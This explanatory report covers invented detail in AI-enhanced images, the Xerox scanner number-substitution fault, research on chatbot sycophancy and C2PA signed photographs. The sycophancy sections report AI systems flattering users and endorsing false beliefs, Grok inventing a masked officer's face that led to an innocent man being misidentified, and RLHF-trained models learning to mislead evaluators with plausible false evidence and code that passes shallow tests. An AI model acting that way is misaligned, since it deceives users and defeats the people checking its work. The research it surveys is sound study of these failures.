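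Jim Bueermann, a former police chief who heads the Center on Police and AI, told FOX 13 that such pictures waste investigators' time, and that people may not call the police if the person they suspect looks different from the fake. He was describing likely harms and did not cite an actual lost tip. He also rejected a comparison with police sketches. A sketch draws on a witness's memory and looks like a drawing, while viewers have no reason to allow for error in a sharp photograph. Lead Stories (2025) found that one poster even presented a crisp AI-made video as the FBI's own, then admitted using generative tools.

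Four months later, on 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. The officer wore a mask throughout the footage, according to Lead Stories (2026), and users uploaded stills to Grok and asked it to remove the mask. PolitiFact (2026) reports that Grok complied and filled in part of the face. A blurred face still limits what the person might look like, but a mask hides the mouth and chin completely, so the model had to invent them. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) showed an original still next to an altered one so readers could see what had been added.

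The name of an uninvolved man soon circulated with the invented face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) established that he was not the officer and lived in another state. The rumour also spread to a second man with the same name, whose employer had to announce that it had no known connection with the officer. By then, an AI warning on the original post would have done little to help either man, because people were repeating a name, and the name did not show that it came from an AI picture.

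Later that month federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed a nurse, Alex Pretti, and someone used AI to sharpen a frame of genuine video of the shooting. The sharpened image shows one agent without a head and a leg merging with a gun on the ground, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026). Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, confirmed to AFP that the picture came from a real frame and said that AI enhancement "tends to hallucinate details". People also spread a manipulated picture of Pretti holding a gun, as Briceño (2026) reported in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*. An object in the wrong hand may be harder to notice than a missing head, and it could change a viewer's opinion of who was to blame.

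Enhancement can also make a fake more convincing. After a shooting in Idaho in August 2026, PolitiFact traced a sharp picture of a gunman to a low-definition version that had probably already been manipulated with AI. Other users appeared to have enhanced that version further.

Fact-checkers exposed most of these pictures within days because the events were famous and the original footage was public. A sharpened doorbell video of a burglar, sent to the neighbours, will rarely get that scrutiny. The cases also contain no information about how Grok's developer trained it, so they can't establish that preference training caused the invented faces. Users asked for a clear face, and Grok produced one instead of telling them that the recording did not contain one.

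### Washington v. Puloka

In March 2024 a court in King County, Washington, had to decide whether jurors could see a video that everyone involved knew had been altered with AI. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting, and a bystander had recorded about ten blurry seconds of it on an iPhone. The original was already in evidence. Puloka's lawyers also wanted to show a version that a videographer had processed with an Adobe editor and Topaz Video AI, a commercial enhancement program.

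The videographer had no forensic training. According to Resch's guide for defence lawyers, *When AI Invents the Pixels*, he testified that the program added sharpness and smoother edges, but he did not know what videos its developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI. The prosecution called a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16.

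That figure means that at least 15 of every 16 pixels on the screen were not in the recording. Any method of enlarging the video to the same size would have added as many, including bicubic interpolation, which forensic analysts accept. Bicubic interpolation calculates each new pixel from nearby recorded ones by a fixed formula, so a second analyst can repeat the calculation and get the same values. The more serious evidence was that Topaz had added information to the video and removed some of the original information. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the analyst also found altered shapes and colours.

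The prosecution accepted that the enhanced version might be "more pleasing to the eye of a lay observer", but argued that it gave only an "illusion of clarity", according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Puloka's lawyers called the alleged changes "exaggerated and overblown".

The judge excluded the enhanced video on three grounds:

- **General acceptance.** Under the *Frye* test, which Washington uses for novel scientific methods, the side that offers the evidence must show that the relevant scientific community accepts the method. Much depended on which community that was. Video producers use such programs routinely, but the judge chose forensic video analysts, who had neither reviewed this one nor been able to reproduce its results.
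- **Reliability.** Expert evidence must be reliable and must help the jury. The judge found that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened".
- **Fairness.** Any value the video had was substantially outweighed, in the judge's view, by the risk of misleading jurors and of a "trial within a trial" about how the model worked.

The third ground matters for disclosure because no witness could have told the jurors which details of the video to disregard, even though the defence had hidden nothing and the lawyers could have told them that AI had processed it.

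Both sides used the original at trial. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he received life without parole. Resch, writing in late 2025, knew of no appeal court decision reversing the ruling and no published American decision approving generative enhancement of video evidence. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and this one involved only one program and a weak witness. A developer that measured its program's errors on footage of known scenes could make a much stronger case.

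Resch also suggests an argument from the existing federal rules, which generally let a party use a duplicate in place of an original but define a duplicate as a copy that "accurately reproduces the original". Under this argument, a video with generated detail would not qualify, so whoever offered it would have to prove that the method was reliable. The defence wanted to use the enhanced video in *Puloka*, but Resch expects prosecutors to offer the next ones.

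Resch's guide recommends citing Cohen and colleagues' theorem about uncertainty in cross-examination to show that more realistic output is necessarily less certain. This overstates the theorem, because the claim is true only of programs already at the theorem's limit. The theorem alone therefore does not show that a particular enhanced video is less accurate than a plainer one.

### Scanners that changed the numbers

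Machines without generative AI can also make clean, convincing errors. In July 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and noticed that the scan gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it only 14. The machine had replaced some of the figures. In a table of costs, it changed a 65 to an 85, which stood out only because the column should have been in ascending order. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel traces both errors to the machines' file compression.

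To save space, the software in Xerox's machines cut each page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one patch per group. It then pasted a copy of that patch wherever the others in its group had appeared. If it grouped a small 6 with a stored 8, the finished page showed an 8 in both places. A safer version of the method, which Xerox's machines did not use, also stores the differences between each patch and its substitute so the software can restore the 6.

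The false 8 in the Xerox scan looked perfect because the software had copied a real 8 from elsewhere on the same page, so there was no blur to warn readers of a possible error. Xerox had not trained the software on users' ratings or on other pictures, and used the compression only to make files smaller. Any output that replaces an ambiguous mark with a well-formed one can mislead in this way, whatever its designers intended. A disclosure rule limited to generative AI would not cover this case.

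Scanning the page again did not reliably expose the fault. One of Kriesel's machines produced different wrong numbers on each run, but another repeated the same ones every time.

In a call on 6 August, two senior Xerox staff told Kriesel that altered characters were an accepted risk of the "normal" compression setting, and that the settings page and the manual contained warnings. Xerox's support staff had never heard of this risk, as Kriesel recounts in *Conference call with Xerox*. Xerox then assured customers that the factory settings were safe. Within days Kriesel had produced wrong numbers at a higher-quality setting too, and Xerox confirmed that an eight-year-old software bug affected every setting. The company apologised for "any confusion that came from our prior communications", according to The Register (2013).

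This case shows that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a machine copies accurately. Hundreds of thousands of machines had the fault, and eight years passed before anyone made it public. The fault mostly affected small print at low resolution, so the number of wrong documents could be modest. Nobody can now count them, because many offices have thrown away the paper originals needed to check the scans.

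Kriesel saw only two adequate remedies. Xerox could remove this kind of compression, or it could both make users dismiss a warning every time they scanned and watermark each file to warn later recipients. A single notice on a settings page had failed because it reached neither the people who scanned documents nor the people who read them.

Xerox chose to remove the fault and began releasing patches on 22 August 2013. It sold largely through dealers and had no central list of customers, so it could not contact every owner directly. The patches also did not correct files that people had already saved. In March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned the JBIG2 file format for archiving, although Kriesel blames Xerox's use of the format rather than the format itself.

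## Experiments on chatbots trained on users' approval

People who rate a chatbot's answers often don't know the correct answer. They can judge whether an answer is clear and confident, and whether it agrees with what the user already believes. Correct answers may also have these qualities, so the ratings can reward accuracy indirectly. But when a wrong answer is more convincing or agreeable than the right one, training on these ratings makes the chatbot more likely to give the wrong one. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

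Suppose that agreeing with a user raises an answer's chance of approval by b, and that being wrong lowers it by q, because some raters notice the error. Endorsing a false belief then gets more approval than correcting it whenever b is greater than q. The pressure to endorse false beliefs is strongest when hardly any rater can check the answer, because q is then close to zero and even a slight preference for agreement outweighs it.

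### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early study from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more favourable feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the researchers replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

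To test whether human ratings encouraged this, the team examined 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection Anthropic had used for training. A language model described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model used those features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. Its influence was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful answers.

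A further experiment tested Claude 2's preference model, which predicts which answers people will like, on 266 common misconceptions. The model rated a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it rated the false answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the true answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, as the algebra predicts. The researchers had picked each false answer as the most appealing of 4,096 attempts, so less carefully selected false answers would probably be rated lower.

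Training towards this preference model increased some forms of sycophancy in Claude and decreased others. Claude was already sycophantic before this stage of training.

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) questioned how much the ratings explain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they pointed out that agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, separately for sound and unsound user claims. They used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used; Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by raters in five countries.

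| Type of user claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Raters in general do not seem to want flattery, and much of their preference for agreement occurs where agreement is right. Chatbot Arena's voters are a large exception, as they strongly favoured agreement with moral claims that were wrong. They are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, so they are the raters who most resemble the customers who rate a commercial chatbot. The Meta team analysed the choices without training a model on them, so the figures show what such training would reward, but not how much a model would learn from it.

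The effect can occur without human raters. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used one language model as the judge and a second to write the judge's grading rules for values such as supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for that. The team selected 20 values likely to cause trouble and trained a small model on each. The models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests when the rules promoted the value and in 36.9% when the rules promoted its opposite.

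### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reported that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

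The company called this an early assessment. It had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. It suspected that each change had contributed. Neither account reports a test of the thumbs data alone.

OpenAI is more definite about why it missed the problem. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. A model that has learned to earn approval by flattery will do well on all of these measures, just as photo-restoring models can score well on a quality measure while inventing more detail.

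Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because trial users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

Users in the trial had approved of the model, but after the launch OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up" about its flattery. A thumbs-up records someone's reaction to one answer, and people may tire of praise they liked at first.

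### Better at convincing people

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience cannot isolate the effect of training on approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure that effect on tasks with known correct answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common form of preference training.)

In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team then trained it to earn high scores from a program that predicted human judgments, trying one version based on votes from Chatbot Arena and another based on judgments of similar arguments. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a different model earned its reward when its code passed the two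 simplest tests, and ten students had ten minutes to look for errors. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

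Training barely made the answers more correct. The reading model invented more plausible evidence for its wrong choices and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' quick tests but failed more thorough ones.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later reported serious faults in the code for these experiments. The program that scored answers to the reading questions never received the passage, so it could not tell which answer was right and could reward only arguments that sounded good. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. In roughly 86% to 88% of cases, this was too little to determine the answer.

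When the critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer Llama model and instructions to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward models for misleading people.

With the correction, the experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a chatbot can learn to be persuasive instead of accurate when its reward cannot depend on the truth, and can become more accurate when the reward is based on better information. The critics regard the missing passage as a bug that a commercial developer would avoid. That is reasonable for paid raters, since the developer can show them the source, but a ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer about an unfamiliar subject has about as little information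 for judging it as the faulty program had.

### Warmer answers, more errors

Changing only a chatbot's manner can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

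The warm models made more errors on every type of question. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, adjusted for differences between models and tasks, was 7.4 points. It grew to 11 points when users included a false belief in the question, and to nearly 12 when they expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

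Training alone does not explain the errors. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models also kept nearly all their general knowledge and mathematical ability, so they had not become worse at everything.

The models in this study were trained only to imitate rewritten text, not on anyone's approval. But if raters like warmth, a developer who trains on their ratings could get the extra errors as a side effect, even if every rater would reject a falsehood they noticed. The study's title became more cautious when *Nature* published it in April 2026. Instead of "makes them less reliable", *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) claims only that warmth *can* have this effect.

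### Whether users like being flattered

People tend to rate flattering answers highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

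In the paper's 2025 preprint, participants rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality than those from a less flattering version. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may help explain why participants felt less need to make amends. Personal disputes have no agreed correct answer, so these experiments mainly measure how much people like affirmation rather than how much they like incorrect answers. They do show that people can give high ratings to advice that makes a dispute harder to settle.

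In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, none of them labelled. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice.

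*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), a November study from Duke University, compared approval with accuracy in four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions, the objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to flatter mildly or strongly. The team asked each version neutral questions. They then used a separate set of questions to measure how often its final answer was right after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

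| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly flattering | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly flattering | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so only differences within a column are meaningful. The instructions hardly affected the model's knowledge but greatly affected whether it stuck to a correct answer.

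Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the default. The participants had not seen the pressure test, so they did not knowingly prefer a less reliable chatbot. They may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement, because the instructions changed both.

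Neither flattering version in the study scored significantly higher than the default, so a developer whose chatbot flatters more than that default might be able to tone it down without losing approval. But none of these experiments produced a chatbot that was less sycophantic than its default and just as well liked. Explaining corrections more fully is a promising approach, because explained corrections did far better than bare ones in the 2023 tests. Those tests relied on a preference model and outside raters, though, and people who hold the mistaken belief may be harder to please.

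Reducing sycophancy could also make a chatbot stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how models respond when a user endorses an answer and when a reliable source does. Models that seemed less sycophantic also tended to be less willing to revise their answers for good reasons. A developer who tested only whether a model gives in to users could miss this problem.

### Differences between recent models

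Sycophancy varies widely between models. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published tests of 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and some Claude models were close to zero. The newest models tested included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and the other leading systems of that autumn. The researchers did not ask users how much they liked the answers.

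Unwarranted agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 points, when the team put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as a chatbot with a memory might do. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The users in the profiles were fictional, and real memories may have weaker effects because they contain less relevant detail.

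### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A chatbot can also be wrong when the user has given no opinion to agree with, because it answers questions even when it lacks the information to answer them. This resembles invented detail in a picture more closely than agreeing with the user does, because the system fills a gap in its information with something specific.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the rate in September was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

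If two models each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 92% would give wrong answers to about 37 of the other 40, and the one with a rate of 51% to about 20. A low rate does not by itself mean that a model answers many questions correctly. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

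These figures do not show that training on approval caused the guessing. The test consists of factual questions, does not record anyone's opinion of the answers, and does not compare versions of a model trained with and without approval. Another likely cause, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), is that many tests award points for correct answers and deduct none for wrong ones. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing, so guessing raises the average score whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, the average becomes p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and guessing raises the score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

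Developers can lower the rate without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra had a lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and was no less accurate.

### How far the comparison with cameras holds

Fluent prose from a chatbot, like sharp detail in a photo, can hide how little information the system had. Asking a chatbot the same question in separate conversations can expose its guesses, just as retaking a photo can expose a camera's. If the answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Consistent answers are less informative, since a chatbot can repeat an error.

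However, image models and chatbots hide uncertainty for different reasons. Every pixel in a picture needs a value, and Blau and Michaeli's theorem limits how accurate those values can be if the picture is to look natural. A chatbot can say "I don't know" and still sound natural. It has to detect when its answer would be a guess, which may be difficult, but GPT-6 Astra guessed much less than GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy, which suggests that models can get better at this.

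People can, in principle, check a photograph against the scene it shows. Johnson could photograph the same stadium with a longer lens, and Pixel owners can look at the saved original. This is impossible when the scene is gone and no better recording exists, as with a masked face. Users can also check many chatbot answers against sources such as official figures or the text of a law. They usually have no such source for advice about a quarrel, and may have to judge it mostly by how reasonable it sounds.

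Users can question a chatbot, unlike a photograph, but doing so may itself cause an error. In the 2023 tests, Claude 1.3 apologised for nearly all its correct answers too, so its apologies were no evidence of a mistake. Newer models resist pressure better, but the default version of GPT-5.4-mini still ended with the right answer only 59.6% of the time when challenged repeatedly.

Even the strongly flattering version of that model matched the others when nobody suggested an answer. Users can therefore partly protect themselves by starting a new conversation and not revealing which answer they hope for. Asking for a source they can open and read is safer still, because warm models made more errors even on neutral questions.

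Finally, a chatbot can give people different answers to suit what each of them believes, whereas the wrong letters a phone draws on a distant sign do not depend on its owner's beliefs. Naveed and Fain presented GPT-5.4-mini with 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. In a quarter of them, the default version gave both parties the answer that they were not in the wrong.

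## How signed photographs and Content Credentials work

A picture file can include a *provenance record*, which is information about where the file came from and what was done to it. People who have no original to compare the picture with can then consult the record. Anyone can type false information into an ordinary file, so makers of cameras and software have begun to sign these records cryptographically. Most follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its signed records *Content Credentials*.

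### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A *hash* is a short number that a fixed calculation produces from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whatever the size of the file. Changing a single pixel changes about half of those bits, and cryptographers designed the calculation so that nobody could find a second file with the same hash. If a file's hash differs from yesterday's, the file has changed. But a forger who alters a picture can calculate a new hash and replace the old one.

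A *digital signature* prevents this substitution. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may use to check signatures. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the signer turns the hash h into a signature s, and the checker turns s back into h:

s = hᵈ mod n

h = sᵉ mod n

"Mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The numbers n and e form the public key, and d is the private key. A toy version has n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. If a picture's hash is 7, the signature is 28, because 7²⁷ leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 55. The checker cubes 28 to get 21,952, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55, matching the picture's hash. If a forger alters the picture and its hash becomes 8, the signature still gives 7 and the check fails. The forger needs d to make a new signature. In the toy version, anyone can work out d because 55 is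 easily factored into 5 times 11, so real systems use a far larger n, often with more than 600 digits.

The checker also has to know whose public key it is. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular key belongs to a particular company, program or device. Heise's *Photo news* points out that the padlock in a web browser relies on the same arrangement. A certificate is only as trustworthy as the authority that signed it. Anyone can make one that names Leica as its holder, so the checker needs a list of authorities to trust.

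### Building a Content Credential

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera first writes a set of statements, which C2PA calls *assertions*. In C2PA's example, these include details of the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and hashes that tie the record to the image. C2PA requires every standard record to include an assertion that lists at least one action and indicates whether the file is new or an existing one opened for editing. If the file contains new content, the record must also name that content's source type, such as a camera or a generative AI model.

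The camera then gathers the assertions into a *claim* and signs it. The claim includes the hashes of the assertions, and one assertion contains the hash of the picture, so a single signature protects both the assertions and the picture. The assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*, which is usually stored in the picture file. *Authenticated Camera Capture*, by Starling Lab, a research centre at Stanford, describes this step on Canon cameras with special firmware. The camera calculates a combined hash of the pixels and the capture data, and signs it with a key that stays in its secure hardware.

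The signer is normally the camera or the editing program. C2PA also lets a person sign with a real name, with a pseudonym or anonymously, but a manifest does not have to identify the photographer.

When a program that supports the standard edits a photograph, it adds a second manifest. It lists its changes, signs them, and links to the earlier manifest as an *ingredient*. The newest manifest becomes the *active manifest*, and a viewer can follow the links back to the camera. *C2PA Investigations* (2025) follows one photograph through this process. The software engineer Rob Pike took it with a Leica M11-P, and the blog's author cropped and brightened it in Adobe Lightroom. An online inspector displayed both the edits and Leica's original record. The signature on that record was valid, even though the capture date was wrong because Pike had not set the camera's clock.

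A program that doesn't support the standard may discard the manifest, and many websites do the same. The picture then looks like any other unsigned file. If the program changes the pixels but keeps the manifest, the hashes no longer match and the next check fails.

A viewer's software carries out the check. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out the stages, which amount to this:

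1. Find the active manifest and check its signature.
2. Check the time-stamp and find out whether the authority has revoked the certificate.
3. Recalculate the hashes of the assertions, and repeat the checks on each ingredient.
4. Recalculate the hash of the picture and compare it with the signed one.

The software also checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's *trust list*. C2PA requires all checking programs to recognise this list, although an organisation can add authorities for its own use. A photograph signed with a homemade "Leica" certificate would have a correct signature and matching hashes but would fail this check. C2PA (2025) therefore distinguishes a valid record from one that is also trusted.

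If a picture passes every check, a known product signed it and it has not changed since the last signature, but no stage of the process compares the picture with the scene.

### From an initiative to a standard

Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, with The New York Times and Twitter as partners, to promote records of this kind. In February 2021, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA to write the technical standard. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that people often use the names of the initiative, the coalition and the credentials interchangeably.

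Leica shipped the first camera with C2PA support in 2023, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?*, and Sony released a system for signing video in October 2025. By early 2026 the initiative had more than 6,000 members, though members do not have to sign any media.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3 of the standard, dated 5 January, and ImgKey's *specifications index* lists version 2.4 as current by mid-2026. C2PA has submitted the specification to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as project 22144. ISO approval would make it easier for governments and large buyers to require the format, but would not make any individual record more accurate.

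A camera's behaviour matters as well as the format of its records. C2PA's *conformance programme* examines how well a product protects its signing keys and gives it an assurance level. A high level means it is harder for an outsider to sign a fake with the product's key. Because the level measures only security, a camera that invents detail could earn the highest one.

### Google signs every picture

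Google's Pixel 10 phones attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph from the built-in camera app, whether or not AI edited it. Lynch and Hanna explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025) that Google did not want to label only AI pictures, because people might then assume that every unlabelled picture was free of AI. It prefers to separate pictures that come with proof of how they were made from those that don't.

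If a picture already has Content Credentials, the Google Photos app records any edit in them, with or without AI. If a picture has none, the app starts a record only when the owner edits it with AI, so cropping an old unsigned photograph leaves no record.

Each phone creates its signing keys inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip designed to resist attempts to extract them. Before Google's servers issue a certificate, they check that the phone and camera app are genuine, that the phone started an approved version of Android, and how recently it received security updates. These measures earned the app Assurance Level 2, the highest C2PA had defined at the time.

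Signatures can endanger a photographer's privacy. If one key signs all of a phone's pictures, anyone can link an anonymous picture of a protest to a holiday photo posted under the photographer's real name. Each Pixel key therefore signs only one picture. Google's servers verify the phone without asking for an account, and Lynch and Hanna write that they keep no logs of internet addresses that could connect a certificate to a user. Outsiders can confirm that two pictures have different keys, but they can't check the claim about the logs. Clues in the pictures themselves, such as the view from the same bedroom window, can still link them.

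Certificates expire, so a picture needs a trustworthy timestamp to show that the phone signed it while the certificate was valid. A phone normally requests one over the internet. The Pixel 10 can make its own, using a clock that the owner cannot set because it is in a protected part of the system. The clock synchronises when the phone is online and keeps running offline until the phone is switched off. On such a phone, Pike's mistake with the Leica would not have affected the signed time.

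Samsung began attaching Content Credentials with the Galaxy S25, launched in January 2025, but only to pictures that owners create or edit with its AI tools. This warns people about deliberate AI edits, but an unsigned Galaxy picture could be either an ordinary photograph or an AI-edited one that has lost its record. By contrast, if someone presents an unsigned file as an untouched Pixel 10 photograph, there is reason to ask why the record is missing.

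### The camera that signed a flying pug

Protecting the signing key in hardware does not help if the camera's software passes the wrong picture to be signed. Nikon discovered this within about a week of adding Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. Owners could request a certificate online and load it onto the camera.

A photographer, Adam Horshack, then found that a fault involving one shooting mode allowed the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he obtained a valid Nikon signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The cryptography worked as designed, and the signature came from a Nikon camera.

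Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to the customer notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. The suspension stopped owners from loading new certificates, but PetaPixel found that cameras that already had one could keep signing as long as their owners did not synchronise them with Nikon's service. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* notes that honest photographers lost their proof too, because nobody could tell their pictures from the fakes by the signatures.

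Heise reported that other checking sites went on accepting the false images even after the revocation. This is partly because C2PA designed manifests to stay valid after the signer's certificate expires or is revoked, a sensible choice given that a news photograph may need to remain verifiable for decades. A camera can store proof that its certificate was good when it signed the picture. If a key leaks in 2030, that proof keeps a picture from 2025 verifiable, but if the camera was signing fakes from the first day, it keeps the fakes valid as well.

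### Apple Reference Image

Apple (2026) announced a different kind of signed photograph with the iPhone 18 Pro on 9 September. Apple Reference Image signs the readings inside the sensor, before the phone's software can alter them, and later turns them into a viewable picture that the owner can keep alongside the ordinary photograph.

Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own private key on the production line and never releases it. When the owner selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a restricted state that prevents its firmware from altering the readings, and the sensor signs them immediately. Malicious software elsewhere in the phone could still replace the readings with fake ones, but it could not sign them with the sensor's key. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in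 the phone, signs information from outside the sensor, such as the zoom setting.

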